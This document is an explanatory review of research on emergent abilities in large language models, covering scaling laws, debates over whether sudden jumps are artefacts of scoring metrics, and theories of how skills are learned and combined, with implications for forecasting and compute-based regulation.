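# Will AI abilities that look unpredictable today stay unpredictable in larger models? Emergence, transfer between tasks and forecasting

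## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An emergent ability of a large language model is one that larger models have, that smaller models lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the smaller models' test scores. Researchers adopted this sense of the term in 2022, after noticing that some scores were no better than guessing across a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply, while the same models' average error in predicting text fell smoothly. They still disagree about whether such jumps will recur in larger models and whether better methods could reveal them in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, concluded that researchers cannot yet tell whether new prediction methods will make emergence easier to forecast.

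### Training, loss and scale

During pretraining, a language model processes an enormous amount of text. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful outputs. The classic evidence about emergence predates a shift in how models improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from model size alone.

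The pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is about 2.3 if that probability was 10%, 0.7 if it was 50%, and zero if it was 100%, so a lower loss is better. Errors on grammar, recipes and arithmetic all enter the same average, and arithmetic is a very small part of it.

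Scale means the size of a training run, usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token of training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so this rule implies roughly 300 billion training tokens.

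A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or a task score, to scale. For compute, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C the compute and C₀ a constant. Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so each tenfold increase removes around 11% of whatever loss remains. With logarithms on both axes this is a straight line, and it held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Nothing guarantees that it continues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall, and treats any such law as a local empirical model, since the slope can differ from one experimental setting to another.

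Users care less about loss than about downstream tasks, the specific tasks a model is tested on, such as arithmetic or coding. A scaling curve plots the score on one task against compute, with each point representing a separate model. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so equal steps along it multiply the compute by equal factors. The vertical axis usually shows the share of questions answered correctly. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing averages 25%. Forecasters fit a curve to the smaller models' scores and extend it to higher compute. The extrapolation range is the predicted model's compute divided by that of the largest model in the fit.

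### Smooth in general, abrupt in particular

Loss and task scores can behave very differently as models grow. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) describe smooth general capability scaling, in which loss falls predictably and performance averaged over many tasks tends to improve with it. They also found abrupt scaling of specific capabilities. They compare the smooth scaling to seasonal averages and the abrupt scaling to daily weather. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly.

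Their main example is three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right sum less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion-parameter model 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80% of the time. The largest model used about 13 times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter model, an increase that lowers the loss by only about 12% under the formula of Kaplan and colleagues. A forecaster who had only the scores up to 13 billion parameters would have had no reason to predict 80%.

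Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and gave it its standard definition, that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They add that extrapolating a scaling law from small models would not have predicted the ability, and that performance typically stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this definition, but notes that critics dispute whether the abilities appear suddenly.

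In one case that Wei and colleagues collected, a flat curve misled experts. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 stayed at chance even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause and proposed a different architecture. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without that change, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so more scale had been enough.

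The scale at which an ability emerges can differ between model families. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance, while GPT-3 and another Google model, both more than twice its size, did not. Better training data may explain the difference, but nobody ran the experiments that would separate the possible causes. So "emerges at 10²³ FLOP" describes one family of models trained in one way, and is a poor guide to how much compute other models would need.

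### Four claims in one word

A person who calls an ability emergent may mean that performance rises steeply with scale, that nobody predicted the rise, that nobody had measured the ability earlier, or that it is a new kind of ability. Papers shift between these meanings. The position paper *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) found at least four uses of the word, two of them nearly opposite: a property the model was never explicitly trained for, and a property it learned from its pretraining data.

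Steepness describes only the shape of the curve, which is hard to establish from a handful of models. As the position paper points out, if the available models have 13, 70 and more than 150 billion parameters, models of intermediate sizes might well have shown a smooth rise. Some critics also attribute the steepness to how testers score answers. A discontinuity is a stronger claim than a steep curve, because the jump has to go well beyond what the earlier trend and its margin of error allowed. It also matters whether that trend is measured against scale or against time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of frontier training compute at about fivefold a year, and at that rate the thirteenfold increase in the addition example would take a little over a year and a half. If a developer makes that increase in a single release, an ability that improves gradually with scale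 will still appear suddenly in time.

Whether anyone predicted the rise depends on the forecasters and the information they had. Wei and colleagues say that one cannot predict emergent abilities "simply" by extrapolating smaller models' performance, which leaves room for forecasts that use other information. They looked for such information on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models whose accuracy was still near chance, but this did not let them predict the scale at which accuracy would rise. Forecasting also depends on effort. OpenAI predicted some GPT-4 results from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, while some BIG-Bench scores could not be predicted even from models half the size. But the position paper objects that OpenAI knew its target evaluation in advance and had optimised for predictability, whereas nobody had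 planned the BIG-Bench comparison that way.

An ability can also seem to appear abruptly because nobody had looked for it before. Language models accept any input, so, as Ganguli and colleagues argue, whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to ask about them. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on GPT-3, found that they could steer it to any topic. A new way of prompting can also reveal an ability suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where scores jumped once users prompted models to work step by step. On a plot of score against compute, that jump would look like an effect of whichever model people were testing at the time.

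The idea that an emergent ability is new in kind comes from physics and biology. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, call a property emergent when a system reorganises so that a new and simpler description is enough to predict it, as fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water without tracking molecules. The change need not be abrupt. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, agree that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense, and note that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested for it. Testing for it means looking inside the model, and a reorganisation found there may or may not give forecasters any warning.

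Of these terms, people most often confuse steepness and surprise, but either can occur without the other. Water freezes abruptly, yet at a predictable temperature. A sudden change during a training run can also be predictable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studies induction heads, small circuits that a model uses to continue a pattern from earlier in a text. They form suddenly while the loss declines smoothly. The study used an earlier internal signal to forecast when they would form, separately for each seed (the random starting point of a run). This result concerns timing within a run and does not show that anyone can forecast a jump between a small model and a large one.

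Abilities that improve smoothly with scale can also be surprising. Ganguli and colleagues tested language models as recommendation systems, which nobody had built them to be, and were surprised that larger models did better. GPT-3 and PaLM set records on question-answering and arithmetic tests, beating systems that specialists had trained for each task. Wei and colleagues do not call those abilities emergent, because the scaling curves were smooth and predictable, but the results helped move the field from specialised systems to general ones.

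### Past jumps, future models and transfer

The open question has two parts. The first is whether abrupt improvement in past models is evidence about future ones. Performance on dozens of tasks jumped abruptly, and in 2022 the largest models still performed at chance on dozens more, which Wei and colleagues considered prime candidates for future emergence. However, researchers identified the abrupt cases after the fact, often from few model sizes, and training has changed since. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, still finds that sudden transitions prevent researchers from extrapolating individual capabilities from scaling laws, but it also describes attempts to forecast particular behaviours directly. Past jumps are a reason to expect more surprises only if forecasting methods are no better for future models.

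The other part is transfer, which is when a model uses what it learned from one task on another. If that learning harms performance, it is called negative transfer. Transfer matters because forecasting each task separately assumes that the task's past scores contain the relevant information. Suppose a model needs reliable arithmetic before it can solve physics exercises. Its physics scores may stay flat for a long time and then jump, and someone tracking only those scores would have no warning. If arithmetic scores had risen earlier, they would have been a warning. But if every task that needs the missing skill stays flat until the model acquires it, transfer makes forecasting harder because many scores then jump together.

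Transfer looks predictable when measured by loss, though we can't assume the same for task scores. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on kinds of text that differed from the training data. The loss was higher on this text by a roughly constant amount, and it fell in step with the training loss.

Transfer occurs when learning one task helps a model with another. Pooling is a forecasting method that uses scores on other tasks or other models to predict a score nobody has observed yet. Pooling can work without transfer, since two scores may rise together merely because both depend on compute. A strong correlation between scores on two tasks therefore does not establish transfer, and a forecast that relies on their shared dependence on compute will fail once developers start training hard for only one of the tasks. Pooling can also fail when transfer does occur, if an old skill becomes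 useful on a new task only once the model has gained some further skill.

### What remained unanswered, and who needs to know

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, listed more than 200 open research questions, eighteen of them on the effects of scale. Those closest to the matter here are:

- What causes abrupt improvements, and how should researchers define emergence formally?
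- Which properties of a task, and of its relation to the training data, make its scaling predictable?
- Is there a "scale ceiling", a set of capabilities that no amount of scaling would produce, and how could anyone tell which side of it a given capability is on?
- Can researchers break a complex ability into component skills and predict it from those, or find measures that track its hidden progress?
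- Would forecasts of one task improve if they used additional information? Scores on other tasks are among the kinds they suggest.
- Over what range must a forecast be accurate to be of use?

On the last of these, they noted that the task-specific laws then available had been shown to work at about twice the scale of the data used to fit them. They mentioned a proposal from elsewhere in science that a power law should extrapolate over a factor of at least a hundred. They also asked what it would mean for a model to use "the same capability" on two tasks, and how capabilities depend on one another. Without answers to these questions, it is hard even to state claims about transfer precisely.

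Developers and regulators have to act before these questions are settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute for a frontier training run costs about $500 million, and a company has to plan its safeguards before it knows the model's abilities. Legislation takes years. Some rules apply only to models above a threshold of training compute, which amounts to a forecast that dangerous abilities appear above that threshold and not below it. The report warns that compute used while running a model may undermine such thresholds. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made early may be ineffective or harmful, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society exposed. Testing this year's model could give developers and regulators time to prepare for the next one if abilities are foreseeable, but a test that finds no dangerous abilities offers little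 assurance if new ones can appear without warning. As Ganguli and colleagues observed, the predictable fall in loss makes large models a safer investment, so companies keep building them without knowing exactly what they will be able to do.

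## Re-scoring the same models with other metrics

Many of the jumps called emergent depend on how testers turned a model's answers into a score. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that a strict scoring rule can make steady improvement look sudden, and that the same answers often show no jump under a more lenient rule. If that explains most cases, past jumps are weak evidence that larger models will surprise us. Researchers who replied dispute how many cases it explains and whether a smoother score found afterwards would have helped anyone forecast.

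### How steady progress becomes a sharp score

Take a task whose answer has several steps, such as the digits of a sum, and a tester who gives credit only if every step is right. Let p be the model's chance of getting one step right and L the number of steps (L stands for length here, not loss). If the steps succeed or fail independently of each other, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten steps this gives:

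| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

In a ten-step answer, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 80% removes three wrong steps on average and adds about 11 points to whole-answer accuracy. Raising it from 80% to 95% removes only one and a half wrong steps but adds 49 points. Most of the progress therefore appears to come early if testers count wrong steps, but late and suddenly if they look only at whole-answer accuracy.

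Loss is the negative logarithm of p, so p equals e^(−loss) and accuracy is roughly e^(−L × loss). Schaeffer and colleagues suppose, in line with scaling laws, that the loss falls as a power law with the number of parameters. Accuracy then stays near zero while L × loss is large, and climbs as that product approaches 1 and falls below it. A task with answers twice as long needs half the loss per token to reach the same accuracy, so the ability will seem to emerge at a larger scale.

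They concede that the independence assumption is false. Suppose a model adds numbers whose sums have ten digits, and it gets four sums in five completely right and every digit of the fifth wrong. It gets 80% of the digits and 80% of the sums right, but the formula predicts that it would get only 11% of the sums right. The formula therefore explains why a curve might have its shape, but it can't be relied on for the actual numbers. Berti and colleagues object that the 2023 paper claims only a "qualitative" match between the formula and the data, with no error bounds or statistical tests.

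Small test sets make the effect worse. On a test of 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time should solve about one question in a thousand, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero. Weaker models, with a 30% or 40% chance per step, will almost certainly score zero too. The three models differ a lot, but on the chart they form a flat line, as if none of them had the ability at all. With 10,000 questions, the best of them would get about ten right.

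### The arithmetic, BIG-Bench and vision tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on GPT-3 and its instruction-trained versions, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy showed the familiar pattern of jumping only in the larger models. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. By that measure, the models improved gradually with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models' accuracy was above chance. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

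Berti and colleagues dispute both halves of this result. They doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability, because a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 is only one token away from the right answer, 9724, but wrong by 7,000. They also point out that the curve for the enlarged test is plotted on a logarithmic vertical axis, where it looks smooth, but accuracy on the longer answers still rises from under 10% to nearly 100% between models of roughly 10 billion and 100 billion parameters.

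The first objection matters less for forecasting than for deciding what the model can do, because a forecaster can use a crude measure as long as it changes before accuracy does. The second is harder to answer, because for anyone who needs correct sums, the models' usefulness still rises steeply. The re-scoring does refute the idea that the smaller models were not improving at all.

The next test used BIG-Bench. Wei had hand-labelled the combinations of task, metric and model family that showed an emergent ability. More than 92% of them used either exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right, or multiple-choice grade, which gives a point if the model's most probable option is correct. Only four of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics appeared in any of the labelled cases. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that an ability that really emerged at some scale should show up under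 any reasonable metric.

That count would be stronger evidence if it came with a base rate for how often the two metrics are used. If they are very common, most of the jumps would appear under them even if the metrics did not cause the jumps. The researchers answer that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task, and that the jumps did not appear under the others. They also counted jumps automatically, using an index that divides the total change in a score by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. According to Berti and colleagues, the researchers set the cut-off at 100, which is very strict. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an index of only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump.

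For the vision tests, the researchers tried to produce emergence deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear abruptly. They got similar curves from networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create an apparent jump when there is none in the underlying error, but they don't show how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

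Schaeffer and his co-authors wrote in the 2023 paper that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that they had not shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less guarded in an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, where he said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### Multiple choice and the wrong options

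A multiple-choice question has a single step, so p^L can't explain a jump on one. For these tests, the 2023 paper attributed the jumps to the cut-off in the grading and used the Brier score instead. This score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on several BIG-Bench tasks under the multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

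A year later, a larger study with the same lead author found that a smooth score is not always predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, the study followed the calculation from the model's raw output to its grade and measured at every stage how closely the result tracked training compute.

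The calculation starts with the probability the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it might write. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The next step keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one, after which only 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, but converting it to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The pattern was much the same on the other benchmarks.

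Rescaling makes the grade harder to forecast because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Forecasting the grade therefore requires forecasting how larger models will assign probability to the wrong options as well as the right one. Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem, because moving probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only when one of them is close to overtaking the right option, and there is no reason to expect these shifts to cancel out.

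Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate scaling trend to every wrong option on every question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, so the approach might work. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and they left open whether anyone could extrapolate such trends accurately.

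This result limits how useful the earlier one is for forecasting. The Brier score had removed the appearance of emergence in LaMDA, but in the later study it did not restore the close correlation with compute that the raw probabilities had. Correlation with compute is not a test of forecasting, and the models in the study had at most 13 billion parameters. Still, the result gives a specific reason why a benchmark score can be hard to predict even when the underlying loss changes predictably.

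### Thresholds that remained under continuous metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most direct experimental reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved copies throughout training, and plotted each copy's score on twelve tests against its pretraining loss. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer scored about the same as a larger one trained for less time if their losses were equal.

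On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

Du and colleagues then re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved while the loss was still above 2.2, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. On a four-option question, a model that always gives option A 100% gets an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so a model can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident.

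They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results. They estimate how the 2023 paper normalised its scores and conclude that only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing on the four tasks it plotted. If so, the smooth curves mostly show models approaching the level of guesswork, and the ability still appears only in the largest model. Du and colleagues raise a similar objection to studies that track only the loss on the correct answer, because that loss may fall while the wrong answers become more probable at the same rate.

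So a continuous metric can make progress look steady, just as a discontinuous one can make it look like a jump. This is a good argument against relying on any one smooth score, but the evidence for the thresholds also has gaps. Du and colleagues did not re-score the two mathematical tests, which give credit only for an exact answer after a chain of reasoning, and p^L might explain the flat stretch there. They also found a bend in the curve, with scores rising gradually once loss falls below 2.2, so the surprise is when improvement starts rather than how steep it is.

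A forecaster who knows the threshold can use it for other models trained on the same text, since scaling laws predict when the loss will reach 2.2. But forecasters can't identify the threshold until a model has crossed it. It also depends on the training text and on how the developer divides text into tokens, so it can't be used for another model family. Berti and colleagues cite 2025 work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly on downstream tasks after a shift in the kind of data. Du and colleagues warn that larger models are not guaranteed to have new tipping points.

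### What later work found

Some older exceptions to the metric argument are weaker than they look. Berti and colleagues list tasks on which scores jumped even with partial credit, including French-to-English translation and transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet. The translation results are BLEU scores, which are based on how many word sequences a model's text shares with a reference. BLEU gives partial credit, but it is far from linear. Standard BLEU multiplies the match rates for sequences of one to four words, so a perfect three-word translation scores zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In simulations by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, a small change in the error rate per token produced a large change in BLEU.

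Better evidence comes from experiments that control the training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition problems of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. To check whether the all-or-nothing score had caused the split, they replaced it with the largest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously, and the two groups remained. This metric is demanding because it depends entirely on the worst token, and the result may not extend to metrics that average over the whole answer.

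Zhao and colleagues again found two groups when they tested a language model with half a billion parameters. They trained 80 copies of it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, after randomly resetting the last attention layer and the output layer in each copy. One group scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because its models had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The other scored 25% or more. The split was still statistically significant when they measured loss on the MMLU questions instead of accuracy, and in some settings they found groups in the loss that they could not see in the accuracy. The loss on the training text showed no such split.

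When a study plots one model per size, as most scaling studies do, chance can decide whether the curve jumps. The same task gave a sharp curve with one seed and a nearly straight line with another. The average over all seeds rose more gradually because the share of successful runs grew with model size. A smoother metric would not have removed the jump from individual runs, but a forecaster with many runs could have estimated the odds of success.

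The MMLU result also raises a problem that re-scoring cannot fix. If a model fails because it does not know how to answer with a letter, its outputs may contain no sign of what it knows about law or chemistry, and the tester would have to ask in a different form. This problem probably does not explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found, because their models' scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the outset. They suspect that the difficulty of the questions made the difference.

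Berti and colleagues describe two other studies from 2025 with different results. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and measured how many of the facts a model learned. They found sharp transitions as they varied the size of the model and the share of biographies, and these remained when they measured loss. Sun and Wang analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the classic sharp rise with size, although some curves went up and down. The two findings are compatible because a leaderboard mixes models with different training data. If each family improves abruptly at a different size, the average over all of them will still be gradual.

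### Choosing the measure in advance

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, accepted the re-scored results but denied that all emergence is a mirage. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, he compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost nothing to near certainty over a short period. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on whether people care how high she can jump or only whether she clears the hurdle.

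Barak argues that many real tasks require every step to be right, because one mistake in a long chain of reasoning can send everything after it off course. The all-or-nothing score then describes the task and is not an arbitrary choice by the tester. If we could list the steps and measure each one, we could still forecast the whole. But he argues that we often don't know how to break a task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it. Even if we could predict a model's loss exactly, we might not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not. Some theories of emergence go further and treat an ability as a combination of skills that a model must have all at once.

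Partly correct answers are unusually easy to score in addition, because each sum has one short right answer that anyone can check digit by digit. A forecaster in 2020 could have counted the wrong digits in the smaller GPT-3 models' answers and seen that the models were improving. Programming tasks and mathematical proofs have many correct solutions, and a failed attempt may look more like the reference solution than a successful one does. Edit distance would be of little use for these tasks, and it is not obvious what should replace it.

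Even a forecaster who can measure per-step accuracy well has to convert it into a success rate for the whole task, and the formula that explains the jumps also magnifies errors. On a task of 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds 37% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds 13% of the time, so an error of one percentage point in per-step accuracy throws the forecast off by almost a factor of three. Not knowing the number of steps is as bad. At 95% per step, the success rate is 60% for a task of ten steps and 8% for a task of fifty.

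Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo warn that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, some 40 metrics and about ten model families, so a person looking for jumps could find some by chance. A person looking for smooth curves could do the same, since at least one of the 40 metrics is very likely to rise gradually. Finding that metric after the results are in does not show that a forecaster would have picked it beforehand. Even a smooth measure may not be enough, as Wei and colleagues found with the loss on the correct answers.

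The metric argument supports predictability only if someone specifies the measure, and the rule for converting it into success on the task, before the larger model exists. Researchers have since tried this, for example by sampling small models enough times to measure even tiny success rates. All such methods need a task that someone has thought to test, because without a test there are no answers to re-score. Wei notes in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that researchers have not tested every possible task.

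## Theories of why abilities appear abruptly, and what they imply for larger models

A forecaster who chooses a measure before the larger model exists needs some idea of how abilities grow. Some researchers think that models learn skills one at a time and that each skill arrives all at once. Others think that skills improve gradually and that jumps occur on tasks that need several skills together. A third group treats the jump as a phase transition, like water freezing. The theories differ on whether jumps will continue in larger models and on what signs would precede them.

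### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to explain how the loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly. They assume that:

- Predicting text takes a very long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it.
- Some quanta are useful more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
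- Usefulness follows a power law, so the k-th quantum on the list helps with a share of the text proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

Suppose a model has learned the first n quanta. It still predicts badly wherever the text calls for a later one, so its excess loss (the part above the floor that no model can get below) is proportional to the combined frequency of all the quanta it lacks. Adding up that tail gives

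excess loss ∝ 1 / n^α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the model's size, and the loss falls as a power law in size, as it does in practice.

The individual jumps are too small to see in this curve. Learning the n-th quantum removes about α/n of the remaining excess loss. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 for Pythia, a public family of language models. At that value, a model with a thousand quanta lowers its excess loss by less than 0.01% when it learns one more, but it goes from failing to passing a test of that one skill.

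The list of skills, or quanta, has no end, so there is always another for a larger model to learn. A model ten times as large would have ten times as many quanta, but the new ones are useful so rarely that together they remove only 17% of the excess loss. On this theory, larger models will keep gaining abilities abruptly, and each tenfold increase in size will bring more of them than the last.

Forecasters could still predict these jumps. Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs a certain number of examples to learn a quantum, so a skill that is useful a tenth as often takes ten times as much text. If models learn one skill after 10 billion tokens, they should learn the rarer one after about 100 billion. But a forecaster has to name the skill and estimate how often it would help, perhaps before any model has it. Developers also change these frequencies when they add material such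 as mathematics problems to the training text, and a skill could then appear without any increase in scale. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to training on a limited supply of text. It assumes that repeating the text adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text there is.

Performance on a task will improve suddenly if the task needs a single quantum, or several that are close together in the learning order, and gradually if its quanta are widely spread.

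### Are skills really discrete?

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data. They built 500 subtasks and made some much more common than others. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of 100 bits was odd or even. Small networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the discrete subtasks into the data.

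The evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia family, the loss on some individual tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta at once. They admit that it might be simpler to assume learning is smooth, and they say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. They also had only one run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

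They then tried to find the quanta inside the smallest Pythia model by grouping tokens whose errors would push the model's parameters in similar directions. In one group, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory implied −1.08. The researchers estimated an uncertainty of 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory, but also with many others.

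The theory also predicts that if the excess loss falls with the number of parameters with exponent α, it should fall with the amount of data with exponent α/(α+1). In the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, the exponent for parameters is 0.34, so the exponent for data should be 0.25. The fitted value is 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training time, and proposes a "Domino" model in which learning one skill triggers learning of the next. That model makes the parameter and data exponents equal, so the Chinchilla figure for data lies between the two predictions. If some skills are learned only after others, a forecast based only on how often each skill is useful will be wrong about when some of them appear.

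A smooth loss curve can't show whether skills are discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the quantization model and concludes that networks probably learn quanta, the model's units of skill, gradually and in parallel. The total loss would still follow a power law, but a test of a single skill would show steady progress rather than a sudden jump.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study by Kangaslahti and colleagues that measured loss separately for different groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues gave 91 small tasks to copies of models saved during training and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy. The models had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They learned copying first, then simple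 operations on text, and learned multi-step arithmetic late. The order was similar across models, even those trained on different data, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

This supports the idea of a common order. But the copies were about 20 billion tokens apart, too far to show how suddenly the models learned each skill, and the agreement disappeared when the researchers measured progress relative to each model's best score. They also found that models usually learned tasks combining two or more skills after the skills themselves. The basic quantization model has no such dependencies, although Michaud and colleagues had suggested that a hierarchy of skills might be more realistic.

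### Tasks that combine skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) base their theory on combinations of skills. They assume that each piece of text draws on a random set of skills, and that a model's errors on multiple-choice questions about the text track its excess loss. They take the scaling law as given and make no assumptions about how training works.

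They start from the fact that a small change in total loss can mean a large change in excess loss, the part above the minimum achievable loss. By the Chinchilla law, that minimum is 1.61, and a model with 10 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens has a loss of about 2.11. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the loss is about 1.86. The total falls by only 12%, but the excess halves, from 0.50 to 0.25.

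Arora and Goyal prove that, under their assumptions, halving the excess loss makes a model at least as competent at pairs of skills as it was at single skills. Halving it again does the same for groups of four. Each halving takes about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, or 100 times the compute.

In their example, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at single skills, and its successor, trained on 10 trillion, is good at most groups of eight skills. With 10,000 skills there are about 10³² such groups, far more than any training text could contain, so the successor must be combining skills in ways it has never seen. This would be transfer on a huge scale, and its timing would be predictable.

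On this theory, larger models will handle increasingly complex combinations of skills, but without sudden jumps. The guaranteed performance curve for pairs is the earlier curve for single skills shifted to a lower loss, so Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". Their guarantee covers most combinations without identifying which ones, and it applies only to text like the training data. They also can't predict how fast the loss falls in a specialised area such as mathematics, which forecasters often want to know.

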